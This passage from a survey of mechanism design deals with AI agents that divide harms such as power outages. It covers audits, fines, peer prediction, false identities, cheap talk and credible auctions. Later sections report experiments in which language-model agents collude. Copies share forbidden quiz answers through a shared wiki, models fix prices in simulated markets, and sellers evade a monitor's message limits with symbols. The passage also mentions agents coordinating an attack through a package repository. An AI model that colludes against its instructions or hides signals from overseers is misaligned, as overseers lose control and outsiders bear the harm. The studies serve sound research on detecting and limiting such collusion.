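The rules above require the operator to know how likely each loss is. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, drop this requirement for a group that shares a resource over many rounds. In each round the planner gives the resource to the agent with the highest report and may then audit that agent. The planner can't take the resource back and can penalize a liar only by excluding it from all later rounds.

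In the simplest scheme from Dai and his co-authors, the planner audits each winner with the same probability p. The resource is worth at most 1 in a round, so an agent can gain at most 1 by lying, and honesty is better whenever p times the agent's expected future benefit is at least 1. They prove that with K agents, the total welfare lost through misallocation is at most K(K − 1)/p in every equilibrium, however many rounds there are. With three agents and p = 0.1, the limit is 60. But the number of audits grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

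The main scheme, *AdaAudit*, audits agents less often when they have more to lose. Agents have much to lose at the start and little near the end, so audits become more frequent over time. To set the audit probabilities, the planner uses past rounds to estimate how often each agent would win if everyone were honest. Agents could distort these estimates, so the planner lets every agent flag any estimate that looks biased, and flagging honestly is in their interest. The scheme has an equilibrium in which the total welfare lost is at most K² for K agents, or 9 for three, and the number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

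The scheme audits a small share of rounds only over a long horizon. Suppose three agents each win a third of the time and one of them always values the resource at 0.5 or more. The formula then requires an audit in each of the last 240 rounds. The total is roughly 580 audits over 1,000 rounds, but only about 2,200 over a million. The guarantee is also weaker than for the simple scheme, because other equilibria may be worse.

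Exclusion is an awkward penalty when agents divide a harm. A hospital barred from exemptions would have its power cut even when the cut would do far more harm there than anywhere else, and its patients would suffer because its agent lied.

Das and colleagues instead assume that, once an agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. A best policy may not exist, as in the example where the agency had to audit slightly more than a quarter of high claims. But their algorithm finds a policy as close to optimal as the agency wants, in time that grows with the square of the number of types. An agency that doesn't know the mix of applicants can learn from its results, even if the mix changes every round. Its average shortfall per round against the best fixed policy then shrinks towards zero.

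When the audit budget is fixed, one agent's lie also makes it safer for others to lie. If everyone claims the higher payment, the agency has to spread its audits over all the claims. In the example, Das and his co-authors' results imply that an agency that can audit at most a quarter of applicants can't rule out an equilibrium in which everyone claims the higher payment.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, consider a budget of B audits for k scarce places, such as housing for homeless people. Honesty is an equilibrium if (1 + f)B/k is at least 1, where f is the fine as a multiple of what a place is worth. With a fine of nine times the value, one audit is enough for ten places. If everyone above a fixed score qualifies instead, the incentive to lie is smallest when all applicants who could have gained by lying are equally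 likely to be audited. It can be computationally hard to identify those applicants, or to determine whether any policy would make everyone honest.

### Keeping the promise to check

If the threat of checks keeps every agent honest, the checks will find no lies. An operator that has already received the reports would therefore save money by skipping the checks, and if the agents expect this, they will lie. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, Dai and colleagues, and Das and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the operator can commit to the rule.

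Suppose the operator can't commit in advance to checking reports, a check costs 2, and catching A's agent in a lie saves 10 by moving the outage from B back to A. The operator will then check a report only if it believes the report has at least a one-in-five chance of being false. In equilibrium, agents lie often enough to keep that chance at one in five, and the operator checks only as many reports as it takes to make lying no better than honesty, so some lies always go undetected.

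If the operator keeps a fine of 90, catching the lie is worth 100 and it will check even if only 2% of the reports are false. This reduces lying, but an operator that earns money from fines also has a reason to call honest reports false. Paying an outside auditor for a set number of checks and letting a public random draw decide which reports to check would be safer. The agents could then see whether the operator was keeping its promise.

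### Fines for agents that own nothing

An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so its owner pays the fine, which can't exceed what the owner has. If A's owner is a company with assets of 10, the operator has to check A's report at least half the time. If the company has nothing, the operator has to check every time. For a care home that stands to lose 40 and has only 5, the probability of a check would have to be 40/45, or 89%. The operator therefore has to check the poorest sites most often, even if they are no less honest. A deposit makes the fine easier to collect but doesn't help a site that can't afford one.

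The fine may also have to do more than cancel the gain from lying. Suppose A's agent exaggerates by habit, without being told to, and its owner could prevent this by spending 3 on supervision. Supervision and honesty would together cost the owner 13. If the owner does nothing, its average cost is p(10 + F). With a fine of 90, the operator has to check with a probability of at least 0.13, not 0.1, before supervision is worth paying for. A higher probability also gives the owner a reason to choose a more honest model.

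Excluding the agent instead of fining its owner would achieve little, because the owner can replace the agent with another model the same day. The exclusion therefore has to apply to the site.

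## Reports about other agents, false identities and collusion

Checking a claim costs money, but one agent's report can serve as free evidence about another's. If a heatwave hits two food warehouses on the same street, an outage will probably cause large losses at both or at neither. An operator can use this correlation to reward honest reports, but agents can defeat this method by coordinating what they report.

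### Bets on the other agent's report

Suppose each warehouse would lose either 10 or 40 in an outage, with equal probability, and the two losses are the same 80% of the time. The operator disconnects the warehouse with the lower report and tosses a coin if the reports match. If the other agent is honest, an agent whose warehouse would lose 10 has a 60% chance of an outage when it reports honestly and a 10% chance when it reports 40.

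To remove this temptation, the operator adds a bet. Each agent receives 2 if the two reports match and pays 8 if they don't. An honest agent expects to break even, since 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. A liar's report matches an honest one only 20% of the time, so a liar expects to lose 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.

| True loss | Report | Average loss from the outage | Average loss from the bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
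| 10 | 10 (honest) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 40 | 40 (honest) | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 40 | 10 | 36 | 6 | 42 |

Honesty is now an equilibrium. The operator pays out 4 when the reports match and collects 16 when they differ, which averages zero.

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, took this idea further by studying auctions in which bidders have information about each other that the seller lacks. They found exactly when a well-chosen auction earns the seller as much, on average, as if the seller knew the most each bidder would pay.

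Their method also works for the warehouses. Suppose the operator uses the version of VCG in which a site pays the other's reported loss to stay on. An honest agent then loses 10 on average if its site's loss is 10, and 34 if it is 40. The operator also refunds each agent 2 if the other reports 10, and 17 if the other reports 40. An agent can't affect its own refund, so honesty is still best whatever the other reports. But the refund averages 5 for an agent with a loss of 10 and 14 for one with a loss of 40, so they expect to lose 5 and 20, the same as in a lottery.

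The operator keeps 3 on average, which is everything the group saves by replacing the lottery with the efficient choice. If it refunded some of this, the rule would be dominant-strategy truthful, efficient and voluntary, with no subsidy on average. Other refunds would work for a default in which one site bears every outage, the case where Myerson and Satterthwaite found a conflict for independent losses. The payments still don't sum to zero every time, so this doesn't contradict Green and Laffont's theorem.

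One weakness is the size of the bets. To deter a lie that gains an agent 5, when the losses match with probability m, the agent has to lose at least 5m/(2m − 1) on a mismatch. That is 6.7 when m is 0.8 and 127.5 when m is 0.51. A small site couldn't pay such a large sum. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), Jacques Robert proved that Cremer and McLean's result fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk.

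The bets also work only if an agent's belief about the other site reveals its own loss. Suppose an agent whose site would lose 10 hears that the other warehouse has taken a large delivery. It then expects the other agent to report 40. An agent whose own site would lose 40 expects the same report, so no bet on that report can distinguish them. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that once the theory allows for such cases, full extraction is no longer the typical result.

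People also don't behave as the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions* (Nishimura, 2022), 150 people, almost all students, bid against each other in pairs for 40 rounds. In one version, a second-price auction, each bidder also got a side payment between +18 and −42, depending on the other's bid. Bidding one's true value was a dominant strategy, yet bidders kept bidding too high, and the seller earned 83% more than predicted. The average bidder lost money, and the rules didn't allow bidders to stay out. Spite may be part of the explanation, because a higher bid reduced the other bidder's side payment.

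### Paying witnesses to predict each other

The same idea can help with facts that nobody will ever check. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed *peer prediction* for people who rate products and sellers. Each rater reports what they observed, and the system pays them according to how well their report predicts another rater's.

Suppose two neighbours of site C each report whether its backup generator works. A neighbour who checks will see it working three times in four. A neighbour who sees it working thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will also report that it works. One who sees it fail still puts this chance at 60%, since most generators work and one failed test may mean little.

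It wouldn't help to pay each neighbour 100 for agreeing. A neighbour who saw the generator fail would expect 40 from an honest report and 60 from a false one. The operator needs a *proper scoring rule*, which pays forecasters the most on average if they state the probability they really believe. One such rule pays

100 × (1 − (x − q)²),

where q is the stated probability of an event and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here the event is that the other neighbour reports "works". The neighbours don't have to state q themselves, because the operator infers it from what they report.

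| Report | Implied q | Payment if the other reports "works" | Payment if the other reports "fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.8 | 96 | 36 |
| Fails | 0.6 | 84 | 64 |

A neighbour who saw the generator fail now expects 0.6 × 84 + 0.4 × 64 = 76 from an honest report and 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 36 = 72 from a false one. A neighbour who saw it working expects 84 from an honest report and 80 from a false one.

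The payments must also make it worthwhile to look. A neighbour who reports "works" without looking expects a payment of 81, while one who looks and reports honestly expects 82. If looking costs 5, the operator has to multiply the payments by more than five for that gain of 1 to cover it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) show how to balance the budget by charging each payment to someone other than the rater whose report it depends on. With three neighbours, the third could pay the first for predicting the second's report.

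However, both neighbours could also agree to report "works" every time without looking. Each would then receive 96, compared with 82 from honesty, and neither would gain by changing its report. The warehouse bets have the same problem. If both agents always report 40, their reports always match, and each agent loses 10.5 on average, compared with 11 under honesty. The operator pays out 4 each time for what is again a lottery. These equilibria exist because the operator compares the reports only with each other, not with the facts.

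Peer prediction also works only if what one witness sees is related to what the other sees. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a failed attempt to make graders honest by scoring each one against a figure unrelated to that grader's observations. A grader who always gave the same grade would have done at least as well as an honest one.

More recent designs deal with some of these problems. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 rule under which no equilibrium rewards agents more than honest reporting does. It also cites a proof that if the designer doesn't know how likely each observation is, no such rule can stop the witnesses from all swapping labels, for example by reporting "fails" whenever they see the generator working. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. One model predicts a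 second model's answer with and without seeing a third model's answer, and comparing the two predictions shows how informative the third model's answer is.

The operator in the example had to know the figures of 80% and 60%. Han and colleagues show how to learn such beliefs over many rounds. The operator starts with payments large enough to make honesty the best choice under every belief that fits the evidence so far, then lowers them as the evidence grows. With high probability, agents stay honest throughout. Compared with already knowing the beliefs, the total extra cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds about double it. Han and colleagues prove that no truthful rule that learns in this way can do better in general.

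But their agents care only about the current round's payment. A site that expects many more outages might misreport early to shape what the operator learns. The payment also may not keep a witness honest if the witness has a stake in the decision. If site A's agent can avoid an outage by reporting that C has a working generator, a gain of 4 for honesty would not deter a lie that saves A 10.

### Judges who can't affect their own share

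The operator can remove that stake by exempting the witness. Niemeyer and Preusser (2023) study groups whose members know about each other but can't use payments in *Simple Allocation with Correlated Types*. For truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy, an agent's report can't affect its own chance of being chosen, as in the earlier analysis of a single harm without payments. But the report can still help the operator choose among the others.

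In a *jury mechanism*, the operator divides the agents into jurors and candidates beforehand. The jurors' reports determine which candidate the operator chooses, and a juror is never chosen. Niemeyer and Preusser write mainly about prizes, but note that their condition for truthfulness is the same when agents don't want the object being allocated.

Suppose each of the three agents knows what the other two sites would lose. If A's agent is the juror, it names B and the damage is 20. If B's or C's agent is the juror, it names A and the damage is 10. Drawing the juror at random gives average damage of 13.3, compared with 23.3 for the plain lottery. An operator that already expects C to have the most to lose can appoint C's agent as the juror.

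Niemeyer and Preusser prove that with three agents, every dominant-strategy truthful rule amounts to drawing a jury mechanism at random. With four or more agents, a more complicated rule may do better, but jury mechanisms are nearly optimal in large groups whose members are equally good sources of information. A rule that treats all the reports alike has to ignore them, so the agents can't all have the same role.

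Exempting jurors can increase the damage, since a juror escapes the outage even if its site would lose almost nothing. A juror also gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth, so B's owner could offer A's agent a small sum to name C, which would raise the damage from 20 to 40.

### How agents gain by colluding

VCG is also vulnerable to side deals. When sites pay to stay on, A loses 10 from the outage, and B and C pay 10 each because A reported 10. If A's agent reports 0 instead, A still has the outage and pays nothing, but B and C stay on for free. They could then give A 5 each, which would cover A's loss and leave B and C losing 5 each instead of 10.

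This deal hurts only the operator, which loses its surplus of 20, and the outage still falls on the right site. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds a similar pattern in VCG auctions of several identical items. Colluders bid either zero or their true value, never win more items than they would by bidding honestly, and do serious damage only when the coalition is large.

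Collusion costs the operator more when the operator pays the site that goes dark. If that site is A, its payment equals the lower of B's and C's reports. If B's and C's agents both report 100, A's payment rises from 20 to 100, and A can share the extra 80 with them. Refunds based on correlated losses can be abused in a similar way. Two warehouses that would each lose 10 could report 10 and 40, which raises their combined refund from 4 to 19 and changes nothing else.

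A coalition can also push harm onto outsiders. Suppose the operator must cut one of two cables. The north cable serves two sites that would lose 10 each, and the south cable serves two that would lose 40 each. If both northern agents report 100, the operator cuts the south cable and the damage is 80 instead of 20. Neither northern agent pays anything, because the other's report of 100 would have changed the decision on its own. If only one of them had lied, it would have paid 70.

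Under the expected-externality rule, two agents can also gain by colluding against a third. In *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, Csóka (2026) considers three agents deciding on a joint project, from which each is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6. The efficient rule is to go ahead if at least two would gain. Suppose agent 1 would lose and agent 2 would gain, but both claim that they would gain. If agent 3 honestly reports a loss, the project still goes ahead. The first two agents' combined payoff rises from 1 to 6, while agent 3's falls from −1 to −8.

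Under Csóka's alternative, a rule called TU-GUM, the operator processes the reports one at a time. Whenever one agent's report changes what another can expect, the two settle the difference between themselves, so the payments always balance. In the example, this guarantees an honest agent 3 on average, whatever the others report. Since the three guarantees add up to 9, the most the group can achieve, a coalition can't expect to gain at an honest outsider's expense.

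The guarantee applies before an agent learns its own type, and it requires the operator to know how likely each type is. The types must also be independent, so an operator can't simply combine this rule with bets that rely on correlated losses.

### Invented agents

One owner can also form a coalition alone by registering several agents. If a single northern site would lose 20, its owner could enter it as two sites with reported losses of 100 each. The operator would again cut the south cable, and the owner would pay nothing under either name. In a 2004 paper, Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara showed that such *false-name* bids can be profitable in VCG auctions of several items, and that no efficient auction can rule them out in general.

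An agent can also use false names to split a loss claim, as when a compensation fund is divided. False names are worse when the group has to assign a burden, because an invented agent can accept the burden and then fail to carry it. The owner therefore wants the invented agent to be chosen, whereas the owner of an invented bidder that wins a painting has to pay for it.

Suppose A's owner registers an empty building, D, and reports a loss of 0 for it. If sites pay to stay on, the operator disconnects D, and A, B and C stay on for free. If the operator instead pays the site it disconnects, A's owner also collects 10. In both cases, disconnecting D doesn't reduce demand, so the grid is still short of power and the operator has to make an emergency cut that may affect C.

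Even a lottery, which ignores reports, can fail. If A's owner adds two empty buildings to the lottery, A's chance of an outage falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and 40% of the time the operator cuts off a building that uses no power. An electricity meter would expose this trick quickly. A shell company that accepts a load of waste or a share of a debt and then goes bankrupt may be harder to detect.

AI agents make false identities easier to create, because an owner can start another copy of a model almost at once. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) mentions proposals to give agents persistent cryptographic identities. These could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that two agents have different owners. The operator could instead allow one agent per meter, or require a deposit large enough to cover the damage if an agent doesn't carry its burden.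 Some honest sites couldn't afford the deposit.

### Copies of one model

Several real sites may also use the same AI model, and their agents may then make the same mistakes. If two of these agents misread C's maintenance log in the same way and both report a working generator, peer prediction rewards them for agreeing. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, cite evidence that language models' wrong answers are highly correlated.

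Giving the copies different evidence may help. In a numerical example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use AI to screen job applicants. If one AI reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same documents.

Copies of a model are also good at coordinating without communication. Ballestero and colleagues gave people and 16 language models open-ended prompts, such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When different answers earned the reward, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Copies may therefore find an uninformative equilibrium, such as always reporting "works", more easily than people.

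*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model coordinate even when their instructions forbid it. The study responded to events such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents organised using a package repository as a message board. Between 2 and 128 copies took a four-question quiz with made-up answers. Each copy had two of the answers in its notes and could write on a shared wiki, but could read a page only by typing its exact title. The prompt banned sharing answers and didn't mention that the other players were copies.

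Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on a page written by another copy and used it. Averaged over five models, this rate was 17% with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. More capable models didn't collude more. At 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

The behaviour of pairs predicted collusion in groups of 16 or fewer with a median error of no more than 2 percentage points. In groups of 32 or more, four of the five models colluded more than predicted, partly because some copies also responded to what others had already written. An operator that tested agents only in pairs could therefore underestimate the risk of collusion in a large group.

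### Collusion in simulated markets, and ways to limit it

Most other experiments on collusion between language models involve markets, where every seller gains if prices rise. Agents dividing a fixed harm have fewer shared interests, because any harm one avoids falls on another. The market experiments are most relevant when the agents can all gain by taking money from the operator or pushing the harm onto an outsider.

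In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four firms, each run by a low-cost language model, set prices for 200 periods without communicating. On a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (monopoly profit), markets with four Claude agents reached 79%, those with four Gemini agents 72%, and those with four DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents gained nothing because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers.

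Mixing models seems an obvious defence, but the evidence for it is uneven:

- In Lee's experiment, mixed markets as a whole weren't significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Only the market with all four models was less collusive than the single-model average.
- *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Pairing agents that differed in patience, or that used different kinds of algorithm, did disrupt collusion.
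- In the quiz game, mixed groups colluded less than the weighted average of the single-model groups, because different models chose different page titles. With eight copies each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, the gap was 6 points.

An operator would also have to control which models the sites use, and the sites may have good reasons to prefer the same one.

Instructions not to collude also have mixed results. In the quiz game with 16 copies, the ban on sharing reduced collusion in 8 of 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded 55% of the time without the ban and never with it. Gemma 3 27B colluded 73% of the time with the ban, 11 percentage points more than without it.

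Monitoring can reduce collusion between AI agents, but pressure from their owner can cancel the effect. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, ran markets with five sellers and five buyers, all language models, in which the competitive price was $90. Sellers that could message each other traded at an average of $90.52, compared with $87.71 for those that couldn't, although the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. When an AI overseer read the messages and could restrict them to five characters, the average fell to $86.24, even though some sellers kept signalling with symbols such as a downward arrow. But when sellers received a message from the company's chief executive threatening to decommission those with low margins, the average rose to $96.26 without the overseer and $96.16 with it.

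Penalties did better in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Two firms run by language models chose how much of two products to make, and could collude by each taking over one product. The table shows how often they colluded severely in 90 runs under each set of rules.

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

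The penalties worked only when the system enforced them. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 100% for repeated violations. The system used fixed thresholds, which agents might learn to stay just below.

An operator dividing a harm would find such a system harder to build. In the simulated market, the system could compare the firms' output with a calculated competitive level. The operator doesn't know the true losses, so when two warehouses report the same figure, it can't tell whether their agents are colluding or the heatwave hit both sites equally hard.

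## Negotiating without a trusted operator

Every rule so far needs an operator that collects the reports and then does what it announced. Two neighbouring sites that have to settle an outage between themselves may have no operator, or one they don't trust.

### When agents can only talk

Suppose either site A or site B must take a one-hour outage, and B's agent decides which. B would lose 20. Its owner will accept the outage if A would lose more, perhaps in the hope of a similar favour later. A's agent can send any message, free of charge and without proof. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*.

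If a message could persuade B's agent to go dark, A's agent would send it no matter how much A stood to lose. B's agent therefore learns nothing from the message and has to rely on what it already believed. Wolitzky (2024) gives this in the lecture *Cheap Talk* as one case in which talk makes no difference. Another is a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two agents split a fixed bill.

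Talk can help if the agents' interests partly agree. Suppose B's agent controls a shared generator with ten hours of fuel. A needs between zero and ten hours, with every amount equally likely, and only A's agent knows the exact amount. B's agent wants to give A exactly what it needs, while A's agent wants A to get one hour more than that. Each agent's loss grows with the square of the difference between the hours A gets and the hours that agent wants A to get.

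B's agent can't believe exact figures, because A's agent would add an hour to each. But A's agent can credibly say whether A needs more or less than three hours. B's agent then gives 6.5 hours if the answer is "more" and 1.5 if it is "less", the midpoints of the two ranges. If A needs exactly three hours, its agent wants four, which is 2.5 away from both amounts, so either message suits it equally. If A needs less than three, its agent prefers 1.5, and if A needs more, it prefers 6.5.

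Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that every equilibrium in a broad class of such models has this form, with the sender revealing only which of several ranges its information falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem. In the generator example, each range is wider than the one below it by four times the extra amount that A's agent wants, so the reports convey small needs more precisely than large ones.

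| Extra hours A's agent wants | Most ranges it can convey | B's typical error in hours (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 or more | 1 (no information) | 2.9 |

Before A's agent learns what A needs, both agents would prefer more ranges. They may not get them, because every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the message.

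Having several things to talk about can help too. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. If the seller says which product is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie, but only because it earns the same from either product. If it privately earned slightly more on one, it might always name that one.

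The two sites that had to share a morning and an evening outage have less need of a trusted operator, because each cares which outage it gets. If their agents name different outages, both want the resulting split and nobody has to enforce it. If they name the same one, they have to toss a coin and need some way to hold the loser to the result.

### When agents can prove their losses

Suppose a storm has cut power to many sites. A third of them lost 10, a third lost 20 and a third lost 40. The sites that kept their power have agreed to pay each of the others what they believe it lost. Each site's agent can show records that prove the site's loss or stay silent, but it can't forge records.

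1. If every agent stayed silent, the payers would assume the average loss of 23.3. Agents for sites that lost 40 therefore do better by showing their records.
2. Silence now means a loss of 10 or 20, or 15 on average, so agents for sites that lost 20 show their records too.
3. Only the sites that lost 10 are left, and the payers take silence to mean a loss of 10.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why vague claims don't stop it. If a seller who can't lie says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

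Milgrom's proof doesn't need the separate steps. An agent that can prove its loss never has to accept less than that loss. Payers who understand the agents' incentives pay the right amount on average, so one agent could receive more than it lost only if another received less. Therefore, no agent can receive more than it lost.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders showed good results and hid bad ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders could benefit from hiding bad results.

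### Where unravelling stops

Milgrom assumes that showing evidence is free and that the other side can tell when an agent is holding some back. Suppose instead that two thirds of the sites at each level of loss never kept records. Agents for sites that lost 40 still show any records they have. But because silence may also come from a site that lost 40 and has no records, the payers treat silence as a loss of 21.3. An agent that could prove a loss of 20 then prefers to stay silent, and the process stops. Every silent site receives 21.3, which is about half the loss of a site that lost 40 and more than twice the loss of a site that lost 10.

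Costly proof has a similar effect. If showing records costs 12, a site that lost 40 gains by proving its loss, since it keeps 28 instead of the 15 that a silent site receives. A site that lost 20 would keep only 8, so its agent stays silent. If the payers have time to read only a few invoices from each site, Milgrom's model predicts that agents will show the largest ones. The payers then assume the rest are no larger than the smallest invoice they saw.

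Unravelling may also not start if the decision is all-or-nothing. Suppose B's agent will take an outage if it expects A to lose more than 20, and A's loss is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 40. The average is 23.3, so B's agent would take the outage without any evidence. A's agent can therefore stay silent whatever the loss, and A avoids the outage even when A would have lost only 10. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) works out when an agent that withholds evidence can do as well as one that could commit in advance to what it will reveal.

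The evidence also has to be held by someone with a reason to disclose it. Only a site that has a generator can prove that it has one, and its agent gains by hiding it, so others can learn little from an agent's silence unless someone inspects the sites.

Finally, proving a claim may reveal information that an agent has good reason to keep secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are close to war over territory. The second country could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the second country refuses the inspection, and they fight whenever its army is in fact strong. A site faces a milder version of this problem if the log that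 proves its loss also contains its customers' names.

Sometimes an agent has reason to keep its loss secret. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies an agent whose counterpart, if fully informed, would leave it with no gain from the deal. In some equilibria, the agent does worse than it would if it had no evidence to show.

### An operator that can't bind itself

The agents may have an operator that collects their reports but is free to decide how to use them. Suppose this operator wants a site to go dark, and the site would lose either 10 or 40. Once the operator believes it knows the loss, it offers exactly that much in compensation. A site that would lose 10 gains nothing by saying so, but it would gain 30 by claiming 40 if the operator believed it, so the operator can't expect complete honesty.

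Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz proved in 2001 that a weaker form of the revelation principle holds when the operator cannot fully commit to a rule, if there is only one agent. The operator can still do as well as possible by asking the agent for its type, and honesty is one of the agent's best choices, though the agent may not always choose it. In an earlier paper, they showed that with several agents, asking only for types may no longer be the operator's best method. This is a serious limitation for work on AI agents that relies on commitment. Tian's framework, for example, assumes that the designer commits to a rule for every future period.

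### An operator that lies about the other reports

An operator can also cheat while appearing to follow its rule. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an operator that talks to each participant in private, so it can misstate what the others said. The paper calls a mechanism *credible* if the operator never gains by breaking the rule in a way that no single participant can detect.

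The VCG rule with charges isn't credible if the operator keeps the money. With reports of 10, 20 and 40, B and C should each pay 10 to stay on. The operator can tell B that the lowest other report was 19, tell C that it was 39, and collect 58 instead of 20. Neither site can detect the lie from its own bill. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price auctions and admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

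They prove that an auction that maximises revenue can have any two of three properties, but not all three, assuming that only the winner pays and that bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution.

| Auction | One sealed bid each | Honesty always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

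In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the seller gains nothing by lying about the other bids. In an ascending auction, a seller that invents rival bids risks driving the real bidder away. That risk deters the seller from lying only if the auction starts from the reserve price that is best for the seller.

An operator buying an outage could run the process in reverse, phoning each site's agent and lowering its offer until only one site was still willing. C would drop out at 40 and B at 20, leaving A to take the outage for 20. If the operator pretended that B was still willing and kept lowering the offer, A might drop out too, leaving no volunteer. That risk should discourage bluffing, though less so if the operator can impose an outage by force.

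The trilemma also limits the revelation principle. In a direct mechanism, all agents report their types to the operator at once, which gives it all the information it needs to cheat. In the ascending auction, the operator learns only that the winner's value is above the final price.

Akbarpour and Li show in their *Supplement to “Credible Auctions”* that bets on correlated losses have the same weakness. In the earlier example, each warehouse received 2 if the two reports matched and paid 8 if they didn't. Suppose both report 40 and the operator tosses a coin to decide which one goes dark. The operator can then tell the spared warehouse that the other reported 10, and charge it 8 instead of paying it 2. The lie fits what the spared warehouse sees, because the other warehouse would also have gone dark if it had reported 10.

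The operator may also have private information. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) extends the definition to an auctioneer that has such information and can misstate it to explain a deviation. A grid operator that alone knows the size of a shortage could similarly misstate that size to explain its own deviation.

### Sealed reports that everyone can check

The simplest remedy is for every agent to announce its report publicly at the same moment. Each agent can then work out the result and the payments for itself. In practice, one agent usually speaks first, and the others can adjust their reports in response.

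A *cryptographic commitment* solves this timing problem. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) explains that the sender first publishes a string that fixes its message without revealing it, and later reveals the message and shows that it hasn't changed. Each of the three sites could publish a commitment to its report, and reveal the report only after all three commitments were in.

According to *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022), Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg used such commitments to design a two-round auction that is truthful, credible and best for the seller. They avoid the trilemma by assuming that the auctioneer can't break the encryption. A cheating auctioneer could still submit fake bids and refuse to open the inconvenient ones, so the design fines bidders for bids they don't open. The fines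 don't always work, because if very high values are common enough, a cheating auctioneer can make unlimited revenue even with a single buyer.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later versions that need only a public channel and can handle some auctions with several winners, though credibility can fail in others.

### Disclosure that depends on the other side

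Software agents may be able to show each other how they will decide, which people find difficult. DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that submit *commitment devices*, such as programs that can read one another. A device can reveal its agent's private information to some of the other agents and not others, depending on how their devices would behave.

Take the earlier case in which agent 2 goes dark by default and an outage would cost agent 1 0.3 and agent 2 0.5. Each agent could submit a program with the following instructions:

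- If the other program would reveal its cost to this one and follow the same instructions, reveal this agent's cost.
- If agent 1's cost is lower, move the outage to agent 1, and have agent 2 pay the midpoint of the two costs.
- If the other program differs, reveal nothing and refuse any deal.

Agent 2 pays 0.4, as it would if both agents were honest. The outage always goes to the site it harms less, neither agent does worse than under the default, and the payments balance. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this combination impossible when agents can misreport, but these agents can't, because the programs reveal proof of their claims.

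DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that agents with such devices can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as each type of each agent gets at least what it could secure if the others jointly punished it. No equilibrium gives an agent less than that. The devices share information with one another but hide it from an agent that deviates, which keeps the punishment effective. In the two-country example, the second country's device could admit inspectors only if the first country's device ruled out an attack on the weak point.

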